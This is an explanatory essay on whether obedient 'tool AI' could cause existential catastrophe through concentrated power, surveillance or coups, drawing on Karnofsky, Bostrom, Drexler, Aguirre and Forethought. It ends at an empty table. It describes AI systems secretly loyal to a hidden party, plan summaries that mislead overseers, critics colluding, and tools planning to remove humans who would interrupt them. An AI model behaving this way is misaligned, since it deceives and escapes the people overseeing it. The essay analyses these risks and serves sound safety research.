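# Tool AI as an existential risk through concentrated power, surveillance states and global complexity

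## What tool AI and existential catastrophe mean

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people use as an instrument. It does what its operator (the person or organisation instructing it) wants. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. Writers who discuss the two together have mostly treated tool AI as a way to avoid the catastrophe, because they fear systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them, which a tool does not do. Others ask whether obedient AI could itself cause the catastrophe. A few people might use it to take power. A government might use it to watch everyone, and so never fall. Or the world's economic and political systems might become too complex for anyone to manage once they all use AI. Writers have used both terms in more than one sense, and an argument that works in one sense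 can fail in another.

### Tools, agents and operators

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the danger from AI far more intelligent than humans. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed any such AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. He proposed a tool instead. Both would first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent would then execute A, while the tool would summarise the calculation for a user, including what A is, its likely side effects, and which other actions would also score high on P.

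Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the program to trick the driver, since it has no goal that depends on the driver's choice. He thought nearly all existing software worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading candidates with a score for each. The distinction depends on whether programmers can separate the calculating step from the executing step and leave out the second, not on how intelligent the system is.

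Critics doubted that this would keep a very capable system harmless. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong judged it only slightly safer than a free agent. Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of rival teams. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. On this view, the danger comes from the person who runs the machine rather than the machine itself, which is also the starting point for the arguments about obedient AI.

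Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four types in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence*. An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, and far outperforms any human at it. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, as an industrial robot does in a limited way. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range; an automated trading system is a simple example. A tool is a system that its designers did not build to show goal-directed behaviour, and Karnofsky's route planner is one. The calculator example is Bostrom's, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, while the robot and the trading system come from a reader's comment beneath the guide.

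Oracles and tools look alike from the outside because both only produce information. The oracles Karnofsky had seen people discuss had aims of their own, and their makers either confined them in a box or designed them with great care to "want" to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense has no aims, so it doesn't need to be confined.

The guide also describes two scales underlying the four types, which are how far a system acts on a set of preferences and how much say humans keep in what it does. Bostrom was less sure than safety discussions usually are that human control is a good thing. He noted that an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended, and that the types are hard to rank for safety once one considers how far each depends on a single human. Unsigned study notes on the chapter, *From Superinelligence*, report his view that oracles, genies and sovereigns might each give the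 operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. In his comparison, oracles and genies offer only limited protection against an operator's foolish use, while a human operator can no longer hijack a sovereign once it is running. The designs that give a person the most control therefore restrain that person the least. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented under *Superintelligence 15*, wrote that institutions normally hold back aggressive and narcissistic men, and that putting one of them in charge of an oracle or a genie removes the constraint. He saw this as a case for giving an AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

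"Tool AI" has a narrow sense and a broad one. In Karnofsky's narrow sense, the AI calculates and reports while people decide and act. In the broad sense, it is any AI that reliably does what its operators want, whether it reports or acts. An obedient genie, for example, is a tool in the broad sense but an agent by Karnofsky's definition.

The arguments about obedient AI rely on different senses of "tool AI". A government that wants to read every message its citizens send needs only software that sorts and scores the messages and prints a list of names, because police officers can make the arrests. That software is tool AI in the narrow sense, no more an agent than a route planner is. An automated army appeals to a would-be dictator because it has no soldiers who could refuse an order. Software that only advises soldiers leaves them in place, so this argument requires agents that obey. Worries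 about complexity can start from either sense, since thousands of traders who follow the same advisory software may move a market much as thousands of trading programs would.

A proposal to keep all AI in Karnofsky's "tool mode" would therefore block the automated army, if everyone complied, but would still allow AI to read messages. The broad sense also assumes that engineers can make powerful agents dependable, which the narrow sense mostly does not. Anyone who expects engineers to fail at this will think the automated army is dangerous for other reasons.

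### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either "endurable", where the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal". Terminal harm includes death but also, in Bostrom's examples, a lifetime prison sentence for a person or permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

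A tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable risk, since humanity could eventually recover, and he classed a temporary worldwide dark age the same way. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable. But by this standard, someone who argues that AI could produce a brutal world government must also show that nobody could ever get rid of it before calling it an existential catastrophe.

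Bostrom then sorted existential risks into four classes, three of which refer to "posthumanity", a stage at which people have used technology to go far beyond present human limits.

- **Bangs** are relatively sudden extinctions, by accident or on purpose. Nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence are among his cases.
- In **crunches**, human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity, for example because civilisation collapses and people have already used up the easy coal and oil they would need to rebuild it.
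- **Shrieks** are futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow. A posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value, perhaps because evolution favours beings that care only about spreading.

World tyranny appears twice in this scheme. Bostrom's crunches include a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world. If "advanced surveillance or mind-control technologies" could by then protect its government against insurrection, it might permanently keep humanity below the posthuman level, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. His shrieks include a "repressive totalitarian global regime" that has posthuman technology but uses it to realise only a small part of the good it could do. He wrote that a small group could found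 such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. The world might then reflect the idiosyncratic values of the system's owners or designers.

In that last case the AI works as intended. Bostrom listed superintelligence with faulty goals separately, so the idea that a machine might ruin the future by serving its owners well is at least as old as his 2002 list. He gave neither tyranny its own probability, but he thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and that shrieks had "substantial probability". He was open that these judgements were subjective, and they predate any AI system that could have tested them. The list has no entry for unmanageable complexity. It would belong with the crunches if it led to a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, but a collapse followed by recovery would not count as an existential catastrophe.

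A "singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top has effective control over its domain and can prevent every threat to its supremacy, internal or external. Such an order could make a regime permanent. The term is neutral and could describe a tyranny, a democracy, a single dominant AI, or even a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves. A singleton could solve coordination problems that separate states cannot, including, on one view that Bostrom later explored, preventing catastrophe through surveillance, but a bad one would be impossible to undo. Lock-in is the general term for a condition that nobody can change any longer, whether a regime or a set of values. A singleton is the clearest route to lock-in, though Bostrom allowed in 2002 that a world government might not be the only social arrangement stable enough to stop progress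 forever.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) redefined the classes of existential risk in terms of "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity may die out before reaching it (human extinction), survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in an irremediably bad form (flawed realization), or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them (subsequent ruination). A stable global regime that blocks further technology became an example of "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation.

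Bostrom puts a regime that leaves billions of people alive in the same category as extinction because he thinks the size of the loss depends on the future that disappears. He borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

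Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time. The future would then hold 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Extinction would prevent those lives, and a permanent tyranny might spoil many of them, so he regarded both kinds of failure as comparably serious.

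This calculation rests on assumptions that Bostrom stated: that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that it does not matter when a life takes place. Someone who rejects the second assumption can still think a permanent world tyranny is about the worst possible political outcome, but would need another reason to consider it comparable to extinction.

### Misuse, accident and structure

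These definitions cover what would count as a catastrophe, but not how one might happen. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts had been sorting the causes into two groups, misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI unethically, for instance to make fake videos for political disruption. An accident means a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on one culpable person or one faulty machine.

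Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings until even competent, well-meaning decision-makers make dangerous choices. Their example was the railways of 1914, which ran as their builders intended. Interlocking timetables meant that a European army had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to start and widen a war that many governments entered for defensive reasons. A useful test for structural risk is whether the danger would have shrunk if one person had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared cases where it would not have shrunk to an avalanche, in which how the slope became so steep matters more than what set the snow moving.

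Their leading AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the threatened state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. War could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting. They used the scenario as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

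Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

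The three dangers of obedient AI fall under different headings in this scheme. A coup carried out with an automated army is clearly misuse. Unmanageable complexity is almost purely structural, since every firm and ministry involved may be using its systems sensibly. Surveillance is both. A ruler who turns it on opponents is misusing it, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted the erosion of privacy among the structural effects because AI makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell. Much of the surveillance apparatus could therefore exist before anyone with tyrannical intentions takes charge of it. The classification also affects the choice of remedy. Restrictions on access and punishment for offenders target individuals, whereas a structural danger calls for rules that bind all competitors at once, and no authority exists to impose such rules on competing states.

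Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later surveyed the dangers that remain when AI is not thought of as an autonomous agent with general capabilities. He called the exercise very speculative and said he had seen few others attempt it. He ended with four questions: what makes global totalitarianism more likely, what makes conflict between great powers more likely, what makes the misuse of AI more likely or more harmful, and what vulnerabilities may arise for AIs or digital copies of human minds that matter morally in their own right. None of the four is specifically about economic inequality. Ngo reasoned that under a somewhat democratic rule of law, unequal wealth alone would probably not stop the kind of moral progress seen in the past, because the poor could still use their political power to demand redistribution. He worried more about an elite whose AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.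 Such an elite might hold power indefinitely, and the more it relied on AI to keep control, the smaller it could be, down to a single dictator.

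## The view that AI kept as a tool is safe

The dictator in Ngo's scenario has AI that obeys him. The people who proposed tool AI also wanted it to be obedient, but they were trying to prevent a different disaster, in which an AI pursues its own plan and nobody can stop it. They proposed different ways to prevent this, and some discussed the risk of a dictator more than others.

### Reading the plan before acting on it

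Karnofsky's case for tools started from his doubts about agents. The Singularity Institute hoped to write a "Friendly" utility function, a formal statement of what humans value, for a superintelligent agent to maximise. Karnofsky supposed that it had succeeded by its own standards, had a formal argument that the function was safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The argument might rest on a wrong definition of safety, for example, or the agent's picture of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after it had changed a great deal. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that whoever switches on an all-powerful agent risks the world on an untested theory.

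A tool stops after the calculation, so someone can read the proposed action and its likely side effects, reject the action, and ask again. This removes the danger that a machine carries out a terrible plan before anyone knows what the plan is. Karnofsky was open to using agents later, and thought people could use a tool to test a utility function safely before giving it to an agent.

Karnofsky also answered two technical objections. Some people told him that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a way of acting. He replied that it would treat its existing data as fixed and report what else would be useful to collect, and why. Once particular kinds of collection had proved reliable, he said, its makers could stop having humans review them. Others thought an AI that rewrites its own code must end up as an agent. He saw no reason why a programmer couldn't run a tool through a set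 number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool.

The safety of a tool AI depends on people understanding its output. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong pointed out that a superintelligent tool's best plan would look like a list of errands, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, even if its effect would be to kill all humans. People could judge the list only through the tool's own summary, so everything would depend on the rule for writing good summaries. If the rule were that people in the future would agree the summary was good, a plan that ended by rewiring their minds until they agreed would pass. People also couldn't train the tool by choosing the better of two summaries, because they wouldn't know what the plans really did.

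A commenter on the post replied that Karnofsky probably meant tools more transparent and much less powerful than Armstrong's, and that weaker AIs could help people monitor stronger ones. This is a fair reading of Karnofsky, but it narrows his claim to plans that a person can follow, perhaps with help.

Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Both seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and with reinforcement learning an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. He had also noticed that no AI researcher who criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used his distinction between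 tools and agents. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, which allows agents but gives them small jobs. In this model, a large collection of services has general intelligence as a whole. One service translates, another designs parts, and others develop new services. AI research could then speed itself up without any single system rewriting itself, because AI would automate more and more of the work of building the next service.

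Drexler wanted to make it unnecessary to build a single superintelligent agent with an open-ended goal. Such an agent would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. A system with a task limited in time, space and scope gains little from extra resources, and its designers can penalize it for using them or for causing side effects. Drexler thought a system could have these limits and still be very intelligent.

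He also addressed the worry about seductive plans. In a 2023 update, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he repeated his advice that designers should score an AI adviser on the results expected if the client accepts its proposal, and give it no credit for getting the proposal accepted. Several systems could compete to propose solutions while others competed to find flaws. Keeping no memory of earlier rounds would make it hard for the critics to start routinely covering for one another. He conceded that commercial competition might still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

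In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that ordinary software could cover everything a general intelligence would be useful for, because the range of tasks is enormous and some would change before anyone finished writing the programs. Drexler's service for developing new services is meant to deal with this. Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text, have since made part of his case easier to believe, because a single model can translate, write code or answer medical questions once someone adapts it to the job. But they also weakened his case, because they suggested to him that general agents were easier to develop than he had thought. He had argued that such agents offered no compelling value, and in 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument for them, but he now considered it likely that people would develop them.

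### Prohibition, proof and prediction

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a ban on AI systems that combine high degrees of autonomy, generality and capability, with limits on computing power to help enforce it. Aguirre wants to prevent machines from replacing humans and escaping their control. In his chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, he counts systems with fewer of these properties as tools. An auction-bidding program, for example, is autonomous but has little generality or capability, while AlphaGo is extremely capable but only plays the board game Go. He urges more care with tools that combine two of the properties.

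Tools that act with some autonomy would need a guarantee, which Aguirre defines as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The strongest reason to believe the figure would be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a human can always shut it down. Researchers can currently write such proofs only for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre hopes that AI able to write proofs will extend the method, which he says Yoshua Bengio and others have explored.

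He thinks humanity would give up little by waiting. AlphaFold, a narrow system for predicting protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He accepts that some cures would arrive later, and that this is a real drawback, but people could still build general superintelligence once someone knew how to do it safely. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society can manage the tools themselves, and only if they stay about as powerful as the best systems at the time he wrote. He also admits that his boundary is hard to maintain. Developers who greatly increase one of the three properties tend to increase the others, and a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

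In 2025, Bengio and several colleagues proposed a more specific design called Scientist AI, which has no goals to pursue in the world. One part produces theories that could explain what people have observed, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their conclusions, so that the system doesn't present a guess as a certainty. The design is meant to prevent an AI from picking up aims of its own because its makers trained it to act or to please people, so it is trained to explain things instead. The group also wanted to use it as a guardrail to check actions proposed by other people's agents. Karnofsky had expected programmers to get a tool by leaving out the instruction to act, but Bengio's group thought it would take a different way of training.

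### Whether tools stay tools

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that such software could form dangerous plans while searching for answers. A programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. If its methods are good enough, the software also plans the search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. A plan that improves the odds of finding a solution might begin by acquiring more computers and eliminating anything that could interrupt the work, including humans, though nobody gave the software either aim. Bostrom concludes that a tool's apparent safety might be an illusion, and that in such a case programmers would do better to build an agent openly, because they could more easily see which criteria would determine its behavior.

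Karnofsky's safeguard comes too late in this scenario, because people inspect the plan after the calculation and the harm happens during it. But the software could only cause that harm if it were able to affect the world while still searching. A program with a fixed data set and no network connection has no way to do this, while one that browses the web and runs code as it works has several.

*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes how a tool AI could become an agent with human approval. The best plan makes good use of all the owner's resources, such as money, energy, influence and the AI itself. So the tool may well recommend that its owner use it as an agent, and the owner may agree.

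The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that competition would push people from tools towards agents even if no tool ever recommended the change. Customers prefer results to advice; a driver, for example, would rather arrive than receive good directions. Human checking is also slow. Gwern applied Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If the human check takes a share *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose supervisors cause half of the delay can therefore at most double its speed by improving its software. The check also takes up a larger share of the time as the software improves. If it starts at 10% and the software becomes 100 times faster, its share rises to about 92%.

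People who work with an AI tool may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested moves and the human picked one. From about 2007, in Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a misclick. He saw something similar in the US Air Force, which struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones. He thought this oversight was becoming a formality.

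Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing, so with enough practice it should match a tool where action is useless and beat it everywhere else. One useful action is choosing what to learn from. On a simple textbook problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, while a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand for an error rate of one in a thousand. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

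Language models fit this second argument less well. Drexler points out in his update that they learned a great deal from text people had already written, without acting. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. A laboratory can apparently train a capable system without letting it act, and then turn it into an agent with little extra work.

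By 2023 people could begin to compare the predictions with events, but contributors to a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, disagreed about the result. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another expected agents by default, and would admit to having been very wrong if the best systems five years later were still basically autocomplete, unable to take a long series of actions without a human, and nobody had coordinated to hold agents back.

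It took less than five years for the leading laboratories to deploy agents widely, which they did in 2025 and 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by campaigners against superintelligence, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that laboratories build agents because users want them and doing so makes business sense.

Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default has therefore proved wrong. Drexler's model has held up better, since an agent that fixes a fault in a program and then stops is one of his bounded services. Drexler also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions, rather than tactical work, to AI, and the wide use of agents doesn't show whether he was right. Gwern conceded that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the spread of agents, though he expected the pressure to use them to continue.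 Anyone who wants AI to stay in Karnofsky's tool mode now needs something like Aguirre's ban and competitors who obey it.

### Whom obedience protects

Even if all these technical worries are unfounded and engineers learn to build AI that reliably does what its operator intends, often called "solving alignment", another problem remains. The argument for this has five steps.

1. The AI does what its operator intends, and nothing else.
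2. The operator can therefore achieve more than before, whatever the operator's aims are. Obedience adds to a person's abilities and leaves the aims alone.
3. Some operators have aims that would harm other people, and some will misjudge what their own instructions lead to.
4. Operators who wanted to do something terrible used to need helpers, who could refuse or go to the police. An obedient AI does neither.
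5. Other people therefore have less protection from the operator than they had before, and the more the AI can do, the more they have to fear.

Obedient AI is already a premise of the argument, so better alignment, in the sense of obedience, cannot refute it and only makes its first step more secure. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw and agents to a pet tiger to illustrate that a tool can be dangerous without a will of its own. Obedience is like a safety guard on the chainsaw, which protects the user but not a neighbour whose tree the user decides to cut down.

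The fourth step is the most open to dispute because it depends on how much of the helpers' work AI can do. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre gives the example of a rich person with bad intentions who wants a new chemical weapon. This person could already try to hire a team of chemists, but it would be hard to assemble one and persuade its members to do something so plainly illegal and dangerous. Aguirre worries that powerful tools would give a great many people "high capability plus high loyalty".

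Bostrom warned that an oracle or a genie might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and that the operator might hold this power illegitimately or use it for selfish ends. He thought the operator was at risk too, since someone can ask a badly chosen question, get a true answer and act on it. It might matter a great deal who chooses the questions and their order, and who hears the answers.

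None of the safeguards described so far was designed for an operator with bad intentions. Karnofsky's relies on a person to read the plan and reject it if it is terrible, but a would-be dictator may welcome a plan for a coup. Drexler's competing critics look for flaws in a proposal, but a ruthless plan may have no flaws for them to find. A proof that the off switch works helps whoever controls the switch, including an operator with bad intentions.

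The obvious remedy is an AI that sometimes refuses. Bostrom suggested an oracle that would decline to answer if it predicted that the answer would have catastrophic consequences. Drexler thought an AI could consult a model of what humans approve of, and the law, since "most AI nightmares involve felonies". Either would give outsiders some protection, but the AI would no longer simply obey its operator, because someone else would have decided what it must refuse. The protection lasts only as long as the operator can't remove it, and a company that trained the system, or a government that controls the company, probably can. A government can also change the law that the AI consults.

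The argument shows that obedience is not enough to keep everyone safe, but not that a catastrophe is likely. Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage if rivals have tools that are about as good. The risk therefore depends in large part on how many people have powerful AI and who they are.

Drexler warned that bounded services could empower bad actors, speed up harmful applications and help people build dangerous agents, and that worries about economic, political and military disruption applied "with full force". By 2023 he thought language models had made these risks more urgent, and he mentioned in passing that they might assist "power-seeking humans". Bengio and his colleagues named misuse by malicious actors among the dangers of AI agents. Their Scientist AI would not be an agent that such people could send out to act, but it would answer questions, so Bostrom's warning about oracles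 applies to it. It might protect outsiders better as a guardrail, if it counted harm to them and the operator couldn't switch it off.

Aguirre writes most about concentrated power. He fears that it will collect in a few very large companies, in governments that use AI to keep control, or in the AI systems themselves. His first remedy is again his ban, because AI that can replace whole groups of people gives their power to whoever controls it. For the tools the ban would still allow, he proposes public or non-profit laboratories under democratic oversight, payment for the people whose data AI companies use, and public funds that own shares in those companies. He would also give everyone access to AI assistants that have a duty to put their users' interests first. He expects powerful incumbents to resist, and writes that none of this will happen by default.

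Aguirre is sceptical of publishing powerful models for anyone to run as a simpler way to spread power. Users can remove most of the safety measures, and free alternatives have not stopped Microsoft, Apple and Google from dominating operating systems. He would restrict what developers may release, much as governments restrict the details of nuclear weapons. Such restrictions would keep terrorists from getting the most dangerous tools, but the companies and governments that already have those tools would keep them.

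## The view that AI tools could let a small group take power

Rulers, generals and company owners have always depended on other people to carry out their plans, and some writers think AI could end that dependence. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the case in detail. Hadshar calls power extremely concentrated when a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future and nobody else can effectively check them. Nothing like this exists today, when no country earns much more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

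### The need for other people's work

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone running a project that size must convince many people that the work is at least acceptable, which limits how abhorrent it can be. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described labour as a valuable good that nobody can seize from its owner, even by locking the owner up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar point about dictators, who need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. Those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader they dislike.

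AI removes this limit to the extent that it can do the work. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of labour, such as hand milling and hand spinning, and people moved to other kinds. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all kinds of labour, which would leave most people with no labour to withhold.

She also thinks AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. New workers take years to grow up. Someone with capable AI could run more copies of it as soon as they could pay for the computers, and those copies could earn the money to run even more.

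Power would not concentrate if everyone gained equally from this, but Hadshar doubts that they would, since rich people can buy more computing power and companies already use some models that they haven't released. A developer that automates its own AI research might also pull far ahead of its competitors by setting off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Her argument about labour doesn't depend on such an explosion, although some of her more extreme scenarios do.

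This view depends on AI becoming much more capable. Hadshar said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if AI never improved on the systems of the time, she would worry only about moderate concentration of the kind seen before in history. Her profile cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But the same researchers gave a 50% chance that all human labour would be automated by 2116. The two questions are similar, so the large gap between the answers is a reason to be cautious about both dates.

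### Seizing an institution

The most obvious way to gain power with an AI workforce is to take over a government. Democracies seldom become full dictatorships, and mature ones almost never have coups, partly because so many people must cooperate for a coup to succeed. 80,000 Hours describes two ways AI might change this. Someone who controls enough military AI could use it for a coup. More speculatively, someone with a vast advantage in skilled AI labour might outwit a whole country, for example by persuading its leaders to give up power.

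In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

A head of state could create a loyal workforce by requiring the AI in ministries and the armed forces to obey the leader personally rather than the constitution or the law. If that leader later cancelled an election, much of the government would comply. The same systems could already have replaced the officials and court staff who might have objected, and the AI might have no way to report wrongdoing. The leader could change the chain of command openly, and the legislature could still fail to stop it, particularly in a country whose institutions were already weakening.

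An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but secretly works for someone else, as a human spy does. Hadshar gives the example of a chief executive whose AI company becomes a main supplier to the government. If each generation of the company's AI helps to build the next, it could pass the loyalty on, until officials are using systems that they believe are under their control but that obey someone outside the government.

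Researchers have trained AI systems with hidden objectives, but according to 80,000 Hours these were basic and easy to detect. Auditors could test a system in many situations, study its internal workings or look for unusual training data. Hadshar isn't confident that detection will be easy. Auditors may not get enough access, and if one company is far ahead, others may not have AI sophisticated enough to examine its products.

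Exclusive access means only a few executives or officials can use the most powerful AI, for instance to plan strategy or break into computer systems. Everyone else lacks the means to respond, and may not know what the AI can do. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties in AI systems harder to find. For example, a military with only one adequate supplier might have to use that supplier's AI to check the supplier's own systems.

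Restricted access also keeps dangerous tools from terrorists, so Hadshar suggests sharing capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. She also wants developers to train AI to follow the law, so that a leader's instructions don't override everything else. More government oversight of AI companies would help prevent a coup by a chief executive, but might make one easier for a government official.

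Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armed forces are notoriously slow to buy new technology. Hadshar agreed that they can be, but pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. She also worried that a military that was slow to adopt AI would have little experience of vetting it if a rival's progress suddenly forced it to hurry.

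She also said that plotters wouldn't need to automate a whole army. Her profile cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. In Ghana in 1981, ten soldiers were enough. She attributes this to soldiers deciding what to do partly by guessing what others will do. If the plotters can convince everyone that they have already won, most of the army stays out of it. But all three countries had become independent only in the previous few decades, so their coups are weak evidence about what a small force could do in a mature democracy.

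A successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country, and no government today makes all the important decisions in the world. Hadshar regards a power grab as one step towards extreme concentration of power, or as the last step if power is already very concentrated. A coup would matter most in the United States or China, where the new ruler might also inherit a lead in AI and use it to dominate other countries.

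Would-be dictators also have a reason not to attempt a coup if they suspect that their AI might act against them. Engineers who make AI more obedient remove that deterrent, unless they also make it refuse to help with a coup.

### Becoming too rich to check

A small group might also gain power by becoming so rich that existing institutions no longer restrain it. Ngo compared workers' prospects with those of horses in the industrial revolution. When machines took over much physical labour, people's intellectual skills became more valuable, but horses had no other skills and lost almost all their economic value. If AI takes over intellectual work as well, the same could happen to most people, although Ngo expected social skills to keep their value because people care about dealing with other humans.

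Some workers might gain bargaining power before they lose it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual workers could become more valuable for some time, because AI may learn office work before robots can do physical jobs. People could use this temporary bargaining power to strengthen institutions.

Democratic governments have a selfish reason to serve their citizens as well as a duty to, since healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens if AI companies provide most of the revenue instead. They borrow the idea from the "resource curse" of states that depend on oil or diamonds and often treat their people badly. In Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats it as personal wealth, and about 70% in the Gulf states, where many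 migrant workers have few rights. Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, is a healthy democracy.

Norway may have escaped the curse because it was already a strong democracy when it found oil, which would be good news for other democracies. Or it may have escaped because 30% is a fairly small share. These few examples can't settle which explanation is right, and Hadshar expects the share from AI to approach 100% eventually.

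#### How a small lead could grow

One country or company might also come to produce nearly everything, which Davidson calls "outgrowing the world". MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a small initial lead would become proportionally larger if growth were faster than exponential. Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage every year, so if two economies share a growth rate and one starts 10% larger, it stays 10% larger. Under faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rises as the economy grows, so the leader grows faster than its rival.

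A simple equation with this property is dy/dt = y², where *y* is the size of an economy and *t* is time. Dividing both sides by *y* shows that the growth rate equals *y*, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If the starting size is *y*₀, the solution is *y*(*t*) = *y*₀/(1 − *y*₀*t*). Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0. At *t* = 0.9, the leader has reached 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110 and the follower 1.0/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

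| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
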